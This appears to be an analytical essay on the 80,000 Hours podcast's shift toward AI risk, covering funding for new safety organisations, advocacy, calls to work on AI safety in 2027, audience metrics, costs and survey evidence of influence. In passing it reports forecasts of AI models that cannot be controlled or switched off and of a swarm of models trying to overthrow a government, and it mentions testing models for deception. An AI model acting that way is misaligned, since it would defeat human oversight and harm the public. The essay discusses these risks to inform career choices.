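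Some of the new opportunities outside the companies are for people who start organisations. Coefficient Giving has listed dozens of organisations it would like people to start, and its Project Tailwind looks for founders and funds them. According to 80,000 Hours, a first grant is between $200,000 and $2 million and requires no preliminary results, while teams with early results can ask for $2 million to $20 million. Exceptional organisations can get far more. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research centre led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Reed interviewed Irving for the show, and the episode's page carried a notice that Resolution was hiring.

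Nadeau told Qureshi that founders are harder to find than money. He wants people who can explain convincingly how their work would make a catastrophe less likely, and good research is only one step in that explanation. A new test for deception, for example, does little good if no company runs it, or if a company releases a model that fails it. Most listeners probably won't meet this standard. Those who do will need employees, though, so the programme could eventually create jobs for many more people than it funds directly.

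In episode 258, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance, described another set of gaps. Air travel has one US agency to regulate safety and another to investigate crashes, and nuclear power has international inspectors, but for advanced AI, he said, "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist." He told Rodriguez that the world urgently needs organisations to evaluate frontier models, investigate incidents, verify companies' claims and hold the companies to account. He also wanted more specialised groups: one to test whether models lie or pursue hidden goals, another to track whether people can still follow the models' reasoning, and others to find out how easily models could help with a biological attack.

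Some of these fields are tiny. In episode 257, Tom Milton estimated that only about 50 engineers in the world work on verifying how AI chips are used, so one more would enlarge the workforce by 2%. By 80,000 Hours' usual reasoning about neglected problems, that makes the field an unusually good opportunity for a hardware engineer. The work is slow, though, because both sides of an agreement would have to test the equipment before trusting it.

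By September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed advocacy, grantmaking, founding organisations and US electoral politics as career paths, alongside research and policy. Grantmaking is included partly because there is so much new funding, and 80,000 Hours warns that much of it might take years to spend because so few people are available to assess proposals.

### Public pressure and politics

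In a monologue that autumn, Wiblin told listeners that "being a pain in the ass" to AI companies had become a real job. He had in mind three recent scandals in which, by his account, Anthropic had backed a federal bill that would make dangerous training harder to stop, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers on weak evidence or none, and Google DeepMind had asked staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise Google.

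Wiblin argued that pressure works because many employees want to do the right thing, and because companies that compete fiercely for talent have to look like the good guys. He wanted investigators to uncover misconduct, specialists to explain the facts to journalists and politicians, and campaigners to direct public attention. He also wanted more of the companies' staff to object openly. He thought such efforts had achieved an impressive amount given how little work had gone into them. The 80,000 Hours summary gives no figures to support this. Pressure probably works best on changes that cost a company little.

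After Democrats won big in the November midterm elections, partly because of a backlash against AI, Wiblin discussed legislation. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber of Congress (67 senators and 290 representatives), and he didn't think tough rules had that much support. He recommended smaller measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and expanding the US government's AI testing body, which had a budget of about $15 million a year. He expected a real slowdown to require another shock at least as bad as the Hugging Face hacks.

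On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published the strongest plan Wiblin had seen from any government. Under the plan, the state could shut AI systems down in an emergency and set binding safety standards. Companies would have to be open with regulators and give licensed outside evaluators full access. The state could also cap how much computing power a company lets its AI systems use for AI research, which would directly limit recursive self-improvement.

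Wiblin thought California could act sooner than anyone else. The state doesn't have to wait for Congress, he thought Washington was unlikely to override it, and the AI companies couldn't move their researchers elsewhere within a few months. He believed any measure to delay AI self-improvement had to be in place within three to six months, so he urged listeners to help strengthen the plan and get it passed. His case depends heavily on his prediction about Washington, because if Congress or the courts blocked the law, it wouldn't matter that the researchers were still in California.

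By then 80,000 Hours had noticed a legal problem with this kind of work. In an advert for its first senior in-house lawyer, which closed on 1 November, it said that some of its most ambitious plans depended on questions it couldn't yet answer quickly, such as "how much policy-related work a UK charity like ...". The 2025 split into a charity and a separate nonprofit evidently hadn't settled this question.

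### "Spend 2027 working on AI safety"

Rodriguez made the most urgent appeal of all in a November 2026 monologue. She argued that 2027 could be the last year when anyone except a top executive at a top AI company can make a difference. She asked listeners to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

The first and best supported claim in her argument is that frontier companies are close to handing AI development over to their own models. METR, whose report she had just covered, attributed Anthropic's faster progress largely to AI doing the work. It found no sign that the process would soon slow down, though Anthropic had redacted much of the report.

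Next, she said that many experts believe humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, with models that are smarter than people in every way and impossible to control or switch off. 80,000 Hours attaches no probability to this. Some recent guests take the possibility seriously. Paul Christiano warned in a set of lectures the show released that month that a swarm of AI models might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Irving had said in June that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, or mid-2028 at the earliest. Clark's 60% was for automating AI research by the end of 2028, which would only start the process Rodriguez fears. Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away, and Reed had argued on the show that automated research wouldn't lead quickly to superintelligence in most fields.

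She then moved from the idea of a point of no return to the idea of a last year in which ordinary people could matter. The second follows from the first if the worst case happens on schedule, but several policies the show promotes would change the schedule. If California capped the computing power for automated research, people would have more to do in 2028, including enforcing the cap. The deadline is also less firm than it sounds because 80,000 Hours, in its own strategy, still considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

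Finally, the appeal assumes that a listener who starts now can find useful work in time. The table shows how many months of work would be left before each deadline after a job search, counting from December 2026. The first two deadlines are Rodriguez's, and the third is the latest date in Irving's range.

| Time needed to find and start a job | Deadline in 12 months | Deadline in 18 months | Deadline in 30 months |
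|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months of work | 15 | 27 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 12 months | None | 6 | 18 |

A new employee also takes time to become useful, so these figures are generous. Many newcomers also rely on training programmes that run on their own schedules. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) warned that many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed by October. A very short deadline therefore makes the advice more urgent for an experienced lawyer, engineer or official, who might start within weeks, but less useful to someone who needs a year to retrain.

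People who follow the advice and turn out to be wrong about the timing might give up salary, seniority or a half-finished degree, and spend months getting rejected. Some of their new skills might not transfer back. In its review of grantmaking, for example, 80,000 Hours warns that the experience may count for little outside AI safety. The loss would be largest for people who left training that would have made them much more useful later. For Todd's graduate, in the invented example above, leaving early makes sense only if there is at least a 75% chance that the work will no longer matter in five years, and Rodriguez didn't claim anything close to that.

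A mid-career professional who moves into a decent job at a similar salary risks much less. If AGI takes until 2034, that person will have several more years of experience in the field. Staying put could also be a mistake, and if Rodriguez is right, nobody could correct it later. She told listeners that this wasn't a small ask and might not work out. Her suggested start (one conversation, one evening of reading, one application) takes very little time and makes sense on almost any AGI timeline, and people can wait for a job offer before they give anything up.

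The monologues mostly tell people to act, a big change in tone from 2018, when Wiblin told listeners that they might find the Olsson and Ziegler episode too far "in the weeds" if they had little interest in AI, machine learning, PhDs or software engineering. That episode's subjects included the pros and cons of a PhD. 80,000 Hours still weighs pros and cons in its written career reviews. Its late-2026 review of AI safety work in national security, for instance, lists slow entry and a serious risk of contributing to harm among the drawbacks.

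Rodriguez had explored the dangers of this with Spencer Greenberg in an interview about staying sane while trying to save the world, which 80,000 Hours released in July 2026. They discussed fear as an alarm that is good for short bursts of drastic action but that people can't productively live with for months or years. On this view, fear may help someone spend an evening on a job application, but it won't sustain a whole year of work against a deadline.

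## Audience figures and what they measure

In an August 2026 recruitment post for 80,000 Hours, De Santis wrote that the podcast's interviews reach "tens of thousands of people" and that the team regularly hears from listeners in government and at leading AI companies. The show had about 127,000 subscribers in late 2025, according to Hutchinson. A few months earlier, people were listening and watching at a rate of 560,000 hours a year. All three figures can be right because they measure people, subscriptions and time, respectively.

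### What each number counts

A download is a request for an episode's audio file. Wiblin has warned that download counts include bots and plays that people abandon. Podcast apps also fetch new episodes automatically, so a downloaded episode may never be played. Downloads are more useful for comparing two episodes of the same show than for counting listeners, because similar errors affect both episodes.

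A subscriber is an account that follows the show. 80,000 Hours adds up the followers on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube, so the total counts people twice if they follow the show on two of these platforms and leaves out those who only use other apps. Subscribing is free and few people unsubscribe, so the total probably includes many who stopped listening years ago. The YouTube channel has also carried other 80,000 Hours videos, and some of its subscribers may have subscribed for those.

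A view means that somebody started a video, even if they left soon afterwards. Podnews' *Agencies agree to only buy on "engaged views"* (2026) reported that competing advertising agencies had agreed that September to use a stricter count. But four days earlier, Podnews' *IAB* (2026) had reported that the IAB, an advertising trade body, thought a new measurement framework was "not needed" because two standards already existed.

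Engagement hours are 80,000 Hours' estimate of the total time people spend with its material. The organisation-wide figure includes the website, videos, podcast, books and audio articles, but excludes the job board, advising calls and most of the time that comes from paid marketing. 80,000 Hours calls its figures a best guess and has revised some earlier ones after changing its tracking methods. Time spent reading a podcast transcript probably counts towards the website, not the podcast.

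The choice of measure affects which episodes look successful. A 15-minute monologue needs eight times as many viewers as a two-hour interview to reach the same total hours watched, if people watch the same share of each. Ranking by views therefore favours monologues more than ranking by hours does.

Outside estimates are less reliable than any of these, because podcast directories and marketing sites publish audience sizes for shows whose statistics they can't see. 80,000 Hours can see its own statistics, although it has an interest in showing growth. A chart position only ranks a show against others on one platform.

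### Growth from 2020 to 2024

The first three columns of figures below come from the review by 80,000 Hours. The last divides hours by subscribers.

| Year | Interviews | Listening hours, all feeds | Subscribers | Hours per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 | 3.9 |
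| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 | 3.8 |

(These interview totals differ from a count of numbered episodes, in both directions, so 80,000 Hours must use a different rule for what to include.)

Listening time and subscribers both roughly tripled in four years, so the time each subscriber spent listening hardly changed, even though the number of interviews nearly doubled. The totals are consistent with two explanations. Regular listeners may already have been hearing as much as they had time for, like the fan who got through barely a third of each episode before the next one came out. Or inactive subscriptions may have accumulated and hidden an increase among the people who still listened.

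In 2024, 80,000 Hours recorded 578,733 engagement hours, of which the podcast accounted for about 65% and the website 27%.

Two averages make the 2024 total easier to picture:

374,880 listening hours ÷ 8,784 hours in the year = about 43 people listening at any moment

374,880 listening hours ÷ 99,416 subscribers = about 3.8 hours each

Both figures seem small, and the second amounts to less than two typical interviews per subscriber in a year. But an average doesn't show how much listening varies between subscribers. If nine out of ten subscribers never listened, the rest would have averaged 38 hours each. That figure would be lower if some of the listening came from people who don't subscribe.

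The total number of hours could come from very different audiences. If each of the 45 interviews lasted two hours, which is typical, the total could come from about 4,200 people who heard every interview or from 375,000 people who each listened for one hour. An audience of 30,000, which would fit the phrase "tens of thousands", would have listened for an average of 12 or 13 hours each.

This difference matters for a show that hopes to change careers. If Harris was right that the show works slowly, the 4,200 devoted listeners would probably make more career changes than the 375,000 samplers. If the aim is to give busy officials one useful idea, the larger group might be more valuable. To tell which audience it has, 80,000 Hours would need to know how many people listen and for how many hours each.

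### What video changed

The podcast's listening time grew by 22% from 2023 to 2024. 80,000 Hours attributed the growth to video releases, because listening on audio platforms such as Spotify and Apple stayed mostly flat. YouTube supplied 20% of the 2024 total, or about 75,000 hours. The other 300,000 or so hours were audio, slightly less than the show's total for 2023, which is consistent with this explanation.

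The change was much larger in 2025. The show beat its monthly record for engagement time by 43% in March, then beat the new record by 59% in June, when YouTube supplied 64% of the time. That could look as if the audience had moved from headphones to screens, but it mostly hadn't. An average month of 2024 had about 25,000 hours of audio listening. If audio was still at that level in June 2025 and made up the other 36%, then:

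total for June = 25,000 ÷ 0.36 = about 69,000 hours

YouTube's part = 69,000 − 25,000 = about 44,000 hours

The two records support a similar conclusion. Together they imply that June's total was about 2.3 times the old record. The old record can't have been lower than the 2024 monthly average of 31,240 hours, so June's total was at least 71,000 hours. Video therefore seems to have added a second audience and left the first about the same size, though some listeners may have switched to video and been replaced by new ones.

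The annual rate of 560,000 hours, equal to an average audience of about 64 people at any moment, is less certain than the table's figures for completed years because it is based on the first part of 2025 and assumes the rest of the year would go equally well. A few popular YouTube videos can make a large difference to a month's total.

80,000 Hours also warned that the YouTube growth might be "less exciting" than growth elsewhere, because viewers there may be less engaged. How much this matters depends on how much less an hour on YouTube is worth. With *d* for the value of a YouTube hour compared with an hour of audio:

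adjusted hours = audio hours + *d* × YouTube hours

If the two are equally valuable (*d* = 1), June 2025 was about 2.2 times as good as an average month of 2024. If a YouTube hour is worth a third as much, June was about 1.5 times as good, and if it is worth a tenth as much, June was only 15% better. These values of *d* are invented, but they show that a modest disagreement about what a YouTube hour is worth can change the estimate from a doubling to a small increase.

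One could also argue for valuing viewers more highly, because YouTube recommends videos to strangers, while podcast apps mostly deliver episodes to people who have already chosen the show. Strangers are more likely to click away, but fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours by themselves. YouTube is probably also the show's best chance of reaching the people Matt had in mind, who have no settled view of AI. Watch time alone doesn't show whether it reaches them, since someone already worried about AI can watch on YouTube too.

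### The comparison with AI in Context

The podcast's audience is small compared with that of 80,000 Hours' other video project, the channel AI in Context. The channel launched in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its second film, in October, was about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, a forum post from 24 December 2025, gives the results to that date.

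| | Podcast, 2024 | *AI 2027* film, to December 2025 | MechaHitler film, to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 45 interviews | 1 film | 1 film |
| Hours of listening or watching | 374,880 | About 1.4 million | About 419,000 |
| New subscribers | About 21,000 (net) | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |

In less than six months, people spent more time on the first film than they had spent on the podcast from 2020 to 2024, a period with 162 interviews. The film had 8.9 million views by then and has since passed 10 million.

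Dividing watch time by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for each film. On average, viewers saw 29% of the first and 35% of the second. According to the post, watch time on AI in Context seems to be lower than on the main 80,000 Hours channel, where the interviews appear. So podcast viewers on YouTube are probably more engaged than the films' viewers, though they may be less engaged than audio listeners.

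The film team estimated that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website. It thought viewers were much less likely to belong to the target audience and were probably less absorbed, but also less likely to have found the organisation some other way. People read the website for 157,239 hours in 2024, so by these estimates the first film's audience was worth between 3% and 300% of that. Because the range is so wide, the film's high watch time doesn't establish that it did more good than the website, let alone the podcast.

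A commenter who works on animal welfare asked the film team what it was evaluating for, and pointed out that advocates keep asking for more animal welfare documentaries without clear evidence that these are a cost-effective way to help animals. The team agreed that it had no final measure of success and didn't know how much impact it was having. It had good counts of views and hours watched, but little data on who was watching or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. It also wanted viewers to act on what they had learnt, but hadn't decided what they should do.

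The podcast's audience is more likely to come back than the films' audience, and a person who has heard dozens of interviews has had many chances to notice the job board or apply for advice. A typical view of the films ended before the halfway point, so many viewers may never have reached a closing appeal. But the first film brought in about nine times as many new subscribers as the podcast gained in all of 2024, and some of those subscribers may go on to the longer material.

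### Cost per hour

A reader of the 2025 review divided the organisation's costs by its engagement hours and got about $18 per hour for 2024, up from about $15 for 2022:

$10.38 million ÷ 578,733 hours = about $18 per hour

The arithmetic is correct, but the result isn't the cost of an hour of the podcast. The $10.38 million also paid for advising, headhunting and the job board, which don't produce engagement hours as 80,000 Hours counts them. It included about $3 million of marketing, and the hours exclude most of the engagement time that paid marketing produced. The increase in cost per hour since 2022 also doesn't show that the podcast became less efficient. 80,000 Hours restarted headhunting in 2023, which added costs but no hours, and the podcast's own hours grew by 36% over the two years.

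According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), 7 of its 50 core staff worked on the podcast early that year. If the podcast had used the same share of the 2024 budget, it would have cost about $1.5 million, or $3.90 per hour. Dividing the 18 operations and leadership staff among the other teams raises this to about $6 per hour. Both figures are rough guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the podcast also pays contractors and the staff split comes from a later year than the budget.

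The film team's retrospective reports $0.11 per hour for the first film and $0.39 for the second, including staff time. If the podcast costs $4 to $6 per hour, an hour of it would have to do roughly 35 to 55 times as much good as an hour of the first film to be equally good value, and about 10 to 16 times as much as an hour of the second. Those ratios are large, but the film team itself thought an hour of watching might be worth only one three-hundredth of an hour of reading. In that case, the equivalent of one reading hour cost about $33 for the first film and $117 for the second, which the team still considered cheap compared with other programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile.

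The films' cost per hour watched also depends heavily on luck, because a film costs the same however many people watch it. The team had expected only 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first film. At nine and a half minutes per view, its total cost of about $160,000 would then have been $20 to $68 per hour. The second film also far exceeded that forecast, which suggests that the first film's success wasn't a fluke, but two successes are too few to predict the average cost per hour of the next ten. The podcast's audience was steadier, at least before video, since total listening time rose every year from 2020 to 2024.

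80,000 Hours has already been disappointed once by the results of paying for a large audience. It spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsored segments by YouTubers in the two and a half years to mid-2025. Its newsletter list doubled to 562,535 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Website visits more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but the average time per visit fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 minutes.

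By the organisation's usual measures, the campaign had met or exceeded expectations on average. But when staff analysed its impact in 2025, they found the adverts weren't attracting especially promising people as cheaply as they wanted. They planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million and put more effort into promoting the organisation's own content, starting with video. In the second half of 2025, newsletter growth slowed and website visits fell. 80,000 Hours said this was mainly because it spent less on finding newsletter subscribers.

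## Surveys and career stories as evidence of influence

To learn whether listeners did anything differently afterwards, which listening time can't show, 80,000 Hours relies mainly on surveys in which people say what influenced them and on listeners who get in touch.

### What 80,000 Hours claims

80,000 Hours writes on its impact page that thousands of people have told it they changed their career plans because of its advice. That claim covers the whole organisation, including its website and advising calls, and a changed plan may not lead to a new job.

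When 80,000 Hours advertised for podcast staff in late 2025, it wrote that the show had produced "good impact returns" and gave two surveys as evidence. In a 2023 survey by its largest funder, 45% of the people who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them called the podcast an important part of that influence. In the 2024 EA Survey, the podcast did about as well as "things like EAG", meaning the EA Global conferences, when people said what had helped them to have an impact.

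### The funder's 2023 survey

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. These risks, such as engineered pandemics or AI that nobody can control, could devastate the world. The respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and training organisations, along with promising people early in their careers.

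*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes some of the 2023 results. Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds efforts to bring people into the field. In one part of the survey, respondents listed the four most important influences on their current career path without seeing any suggestions, so they could write "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Of the 329 respondents, 66 (20%) listed 80,000 Hours. Only university groups were listed more often, with 82 mentions. EA Global and its regional EAGx conferences had 38 mentions between them, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, had 37.

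That is a strong result for 80,000 Hours, because people had to think of it themselves and could name only four influences. But the published list has no separate entry for the podcast, even though it includes influences that only five people named.

The 45% figure is therefore the only one specific to the podcast, and it is easy to misread as a share of everyone in the survey. To convert it:

share of all respondents citing the podcast = 45% × share significantly influenced by 80,000 Hours

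80,000 Hours doesn't report how many people said it had influenced them significantly. If it was just the 66 who had listed it unprompted, about 30 people cited the podcast, or 9% of the total. That is probably the minimum, since anyone who put 80,000 Hours in their top four would presumably also say it had influenced them significantly. If twice as many people felt significantly influenced, the podcast's share would be 18%. These people said only that the podcast was an important part of the influence, and they could have given more credit to an advising call or an article.

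The survey was unusually thorough, at least in its first version. Open Philanthropy estimated that the 2020 survey would take two hours, and many respondents needed longer, whereas the 2020 EA Survey was meant to take 20 minutes. Open Philanthropy also asked in several ways what had mattered, which produced different measures of influence. Leaders of some of the organisations it asked about, including 80,000 Hours, advised on the design. They know their own programmes well, but they also had an interest in the answers.

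### The 2024 EA Survey

The EA Survey is open to anyone involved in effective altruism, and 2,078 people took part in 2024. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours highlights that 59% of respondents selected it among the factors that had been important for getting them involved in the movement, more than selected any other factor. The review also highlights that 34% selected it among the things that had most helped them to have a positive impact, second only to personal connections.

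Both questions made it easier to credit 80,000 Hours than the funder's did, because respondents chose from a list and could tick as many items as they liked. On the first question they ticked 3.7 items on average, so 80,000 Hours received about 16% of all the ticks. The second question was about the "largest" influences of the previous 12 months, but respondents still ticked 2.7 items on average.

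The 34% also combines four services: the website, podcast, job board and advising calls. The podcast's own share has to be worked out from the results for different groups. It was 15.3% among men, 10% among women and 7.6% among people who were non-binary or described their gender in another way. Weights of roughly 68%, 27% and 5% reproduce the survey's overall figure for 80,000 Hours, and with these weights:

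podcast's share = (0.68 × 15.3%) + (0.27 × 10%) + (0.05 × 7.6%) = about 13.5%

Similar calculations give the other rows in this table.

| Factor | Approximate share of respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours website | 16% |
| EA Global | 14% |
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | 14% |
| EAGx conferences | 13% |
| 80,000 Hours job board | 11% |
| 80,000 Hours advising calls | 5% |

The comparison with EA Global is therefore reasonable, but it is weaker if "things like EAG" includes the regional conferences, since 23% of respondents ticked EA Global, a regional conference, or both.

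The podcast ties with EA Global in this table, but far more people can listen to a podcast than attend a conference, so it could be helping a much smaller share of the people it reaches. Advising calls come last, but few people get one, so their rank could understate how much each call helps.

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 9.6% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had harmed their involvement in the movement. Only personal contacts were named more often. Rethink Priorities thought this was probably because so many people had come across both. Wide exposure should also help explain the favourable answers.

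In 2020, 20.6% of survey respondents credited the podcast with a large effect on their ability to help, compared with 37.1% for the website. The podcast's lower share in 2024 may not reflect a real decline, because the earlier question covered people's whole lives and the later one only a year.

### Who answers, and how they are asked

80,000 Hours has also surveyed its own users. In 2022, 61% of respondents said that it had influenced their careers more than any other resource connected with effective altruism, while 7% chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours recruited respondents through its newsletter, its podcast, a banner on its website and paid adverts. It also emailed people it had advised and people on an internal list of those who said it had helped them get a particular job. This is a sensible way to find out what satisfied users valued, but it can't show how common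 satisfied users are.

The surveys give very different shares for 80,000 Hours, mostly because of who took part and how many answers they could give.

| Survey | Respondents | What they chose | Share choosing 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| User survey, 2022 | Its own users | The single most influential resource | 61% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | People in effective altruism | Any number of factors important for getting involved | 59% |
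| EA Survey, 2024 | The same people | Any number of the largest influences on their impact in the past year | 34% |
| Funder's survey, 2023 | People working on catastrophic risks, or likely to | Four influences, without a list | 20% |

The funder's survey is the most relevant to AI safety, because many of its respondents already worked in the field. Bergal warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit and train people for this work. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have made them think of the funder's grantees. The team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

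The EA Survey has a similar problem, but its effect is easier to estimate. About 18.5% of the 2024 respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share who called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved from 59% to 53%, though it still ranks first. Roughly 85% of the excluded respondents must therefore have called it important.

But no correction can add people who never joined effective altruism. The surveys leave out someone who disliked a few episodes and went into banking, as well as a civil servant who found the show useful but has no interest in the movement. Although the surveys can show that 80,000 Hours matters to people who entered the field, they can't tell us what usually happens to a listener.

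A survey of applicants to AI safety training programmes would provide some evidence of the podcast's influence. If it listed the podcast separately from the 80,000 Hours website, the organisers could also compare the listeners they accepted with those they rejected. The survey would still miss people who listened but never applied.

### Memory and shared credit

People are also not very good at explaining their own careers. They can remember when they attended a conference and whom they talked to there, while Harris says the podcast influences people slowly. Bergal speculates that events often make people take a career change seriously after they have engaged with the ideas fairly abstractly online. If the podcast supplied those ideas, respondents may name the conference and forget the episodes.

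Self-reports could also overstate the podcast's influence. People who have listened to a host for a hundred hours may feel loyal to the show and credit it with a decision they had already made. Self-reports alone can't show whether overstatement or understatement is the larger error.

Even with perfect memories, people would have trouble dividing the credit. Suppose a student took a job in AI safety because of a podcast, a university group and a fellowship, and would have given up if any one of them had been missing. Each of the three organisations could truthfully say that the career wouldn't have happened without it, so together they could report three careers when there was only one. If any one of the three would have been enough, removing the podcast would have made no difference, although the student might still name it as a major influence.

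The podcast may also have led some people to start working on AI safety sooner than they otherwise would have. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that having friends in Oxford who thought about AI safety had perhaps made her take it seriously six months sooner. On a survey, people who started sooner because of the podcast could give the same answer as people who would otherwise have spent their careers on something else. If the 30 or so people in the minimum estimate above each started six months earlier because of the podcast, the gain would be 15 years of work. If each would otherwise have spent a 30-year career on something else, the gain would be 900 years.

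### Why nobody can easily measure the difference

None of these surveys has a comparison group of similar people who didn't hear the show, which is the usual way to deal with these problems. Just comparing listeners with non-listeners wouldn't be enough, because people who choose to spend three hours on an interview about AI were already more likely to work on it.

80,000 Hours could create a fair comparison with its newsletter. It could recommend the podcast to a random half of the roughly 560,000 subscribers and later count career changes in both halves. But the difference might be too small to see. Suppose, to use invented numbers:

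- 1% of the 280,000 people who got the recommendation became regular listeners, which makes 2,800.
- 1% of those listeners changed career because of the show, which makes 28.
- One subscriber in 1,000 would have changed career anyway, which makes about 280 in each half.

Chance alone would produce a gap of 24 or more between the two halves about a third of the time, so 28 extra career changes wouldn't be convincing. The podcast could be well worth its cost and still have an effect too small for this test to detect.

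An experiment would work better with a more common outcome, such as applying for an advising call. 80,000 Hours receives thousands of applications a year, so it could look for a difference within months. It would still have to work out how many of the extra applications lead to useful careers.

### The surveys are about an older show

The answers also come from a time when the podcast was quite different. Bergal says that the 2023 survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022 and shouldn't be treated as up to date. In those years, only about one numbered interview in eight was clearly about AI, by the count of titles given earlier, and the podcast had not yet added video.

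The 2024 EA Survey covers a more recent period, but it also came before the change of strategy. Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, said that about 40% of episodes on the main feed were about AI in the two years before the change.

80,000 Hours used these results to argue for expanding the podcast in late 2025. They are reasonable evidence that the team can make an influential show, but weaker evidence about what a show devoted to AI will do, and they might even count against it. Some respondents who now work on AI may have started listening because of an episode on pandemics or global poverty, and such listeners would be less likely to find the current show.

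There is also reason to expect better results now. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more people reached AI safety through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly. A podcast about AI suits people who find the subject this way, but the surveys provide almost no information about them or about the YouTube audience.

### What people say about their own careers

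Individual stories give more detail about which service mattered. Bergal published nine accounts by people working in or around AI safety, chosen partly to illustrate the survey. One of the most detailed is by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher.

Nanda discovered effective altruism at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. At 17 or 18 he met people from the movement at a summer camp, and he later joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He still expected to go into finance. In the second year of his degree he had a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours, which he says changed his thinking. He had been trying to decide whether to work on AI safety for the rest of his life, and he realised that he should just gather information. The adviser also put him in touch with people doing the work, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought to approach.

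Nanda planned to do a master's degree until COVID-19 made it unappealing, and he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he did three consecutive AI safety internships and then joined Anthropic, where he found that interpretability suited him. The advising call is a plausible turning point, but so is the pandemic. He doesn't mention the podcast, so his career is evidence of the advising service's influence rather than the podcast's.

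Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university by searching the internet for careers advice, not through the podcast. She then read a book by MacAskill and joined the effective altruism group at Oxford. A friend in that group told her to apply for a summer fellowship, and she later did another at GovAI. She named the people in Oxford and the GovAI fellowship as the most important influences. 80,000 Hours may have led her to the rest, though someone already looking for this kind of career might well have found another route into it.

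Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Someone gave him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university, and years later he joined MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. There he developed a research agenda and found his first colleagues. He told Bergal that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS." None of the nine people makes a similar claim about the podcast or even mentions it.

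This silence is only weak evidence against the show. If 9% of people in the field would mention the podcast, and Bergal had picked nine of them at random, the chance that none would mention it is:

0.91⁹ = about 43%

If the true share were 18%, the chance would still be about 17%. Bergal didn't pick at random, and most of the accounts begin with a summary by the AI model Claude, which may have left out smaller influences. The stories do suggest that people remember meeting others in the field as more decisive than anything they read or heard. Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving said that a small workshop greatly accelerated his career. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave much of the credit to students who kept prompting him to apply for things.

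A podcast can't do that, but it may make people more likely to go to the workshop, or give them something to say when they get there.

### Listeners in government and AI companies

The show also aims to help people make better decisions in their current jobs, which surveys about career changes don't measure. The main evidence that it does this is the feedback De Santis mentioned from listeners in government and AI companies, who tell the team the interviews are useful for their work.

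There is no reason to doubt that the team gets these messages. The post doesn't say how many there are, how senior the listeners are or what they used the interviews for. People who found an episode useless are also much less likely to write in.

"Useful" also covers a wide range. An official might have learnt enough from an interview to follow a meeting, or might have rewritten a rule because of it. A rewritten rule could matter more than dozens of career changes. To establish that the interview influenced the rule, someone would have to identify the decision and ask what the official would otherwise have done. Officials may not be free to answer, so the team could have more influence of this kind than it can document.

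### Job placements belong to other services

80,000 Hours does count people who get jobs, but it counts them for its job board and headhunting service. Some of these figures overlap, and they come from different methods.

| Service | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Job board | 142 people in 2024, and 40 more in 2025 by the time of the mid-2025 review | People known to have got an opportunity they found on the board |
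| Job board | About 181 | New placements that 80,000 Hours learnt of from a survey of 91 employers |
| Headhunting | 24 from 2023 to mid-2025 | Placements in which the list of candidates made at least some difference |
| Headhunting | More than 40 since 2025 | People the service "helped place" |
| Headhunting | 647 in the last quarter of 2025 | People a hiring manager contacted after learning of them from the service |

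The job board figures include fellowships and volunteer positions as well as jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, because many people never report back. The employers surveyed gave the board a median score of 8 out of 10. According to 80,000 Hours, 45 of them gave usable answers about where their best candidates came from, and about 21% of those candidates came through the board. The employers also reported more weak applicants from the board than in 2024.

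The headhunting figures come closest to measuring a counterfactual effect. For the figure of 24, staff considered whether the search had made a difference, which is fairly easy to ask when a manager has just hired someone from a list. The later figure of more than 40 has no such condition, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the service has improved, and the 647 leads aren't placements.

Some of these people probably listened to the podcast, and hosts often send listeners to the job board, so these totals may include part of the show's effect. A listener who hears an interview, books an advising call and then finds a vacancy on the board could appear in the records of the other two services but not in the podcast's. But plenty of people use a job board without hearing a podcast, so none of these people can simply be added to the podcast's record.

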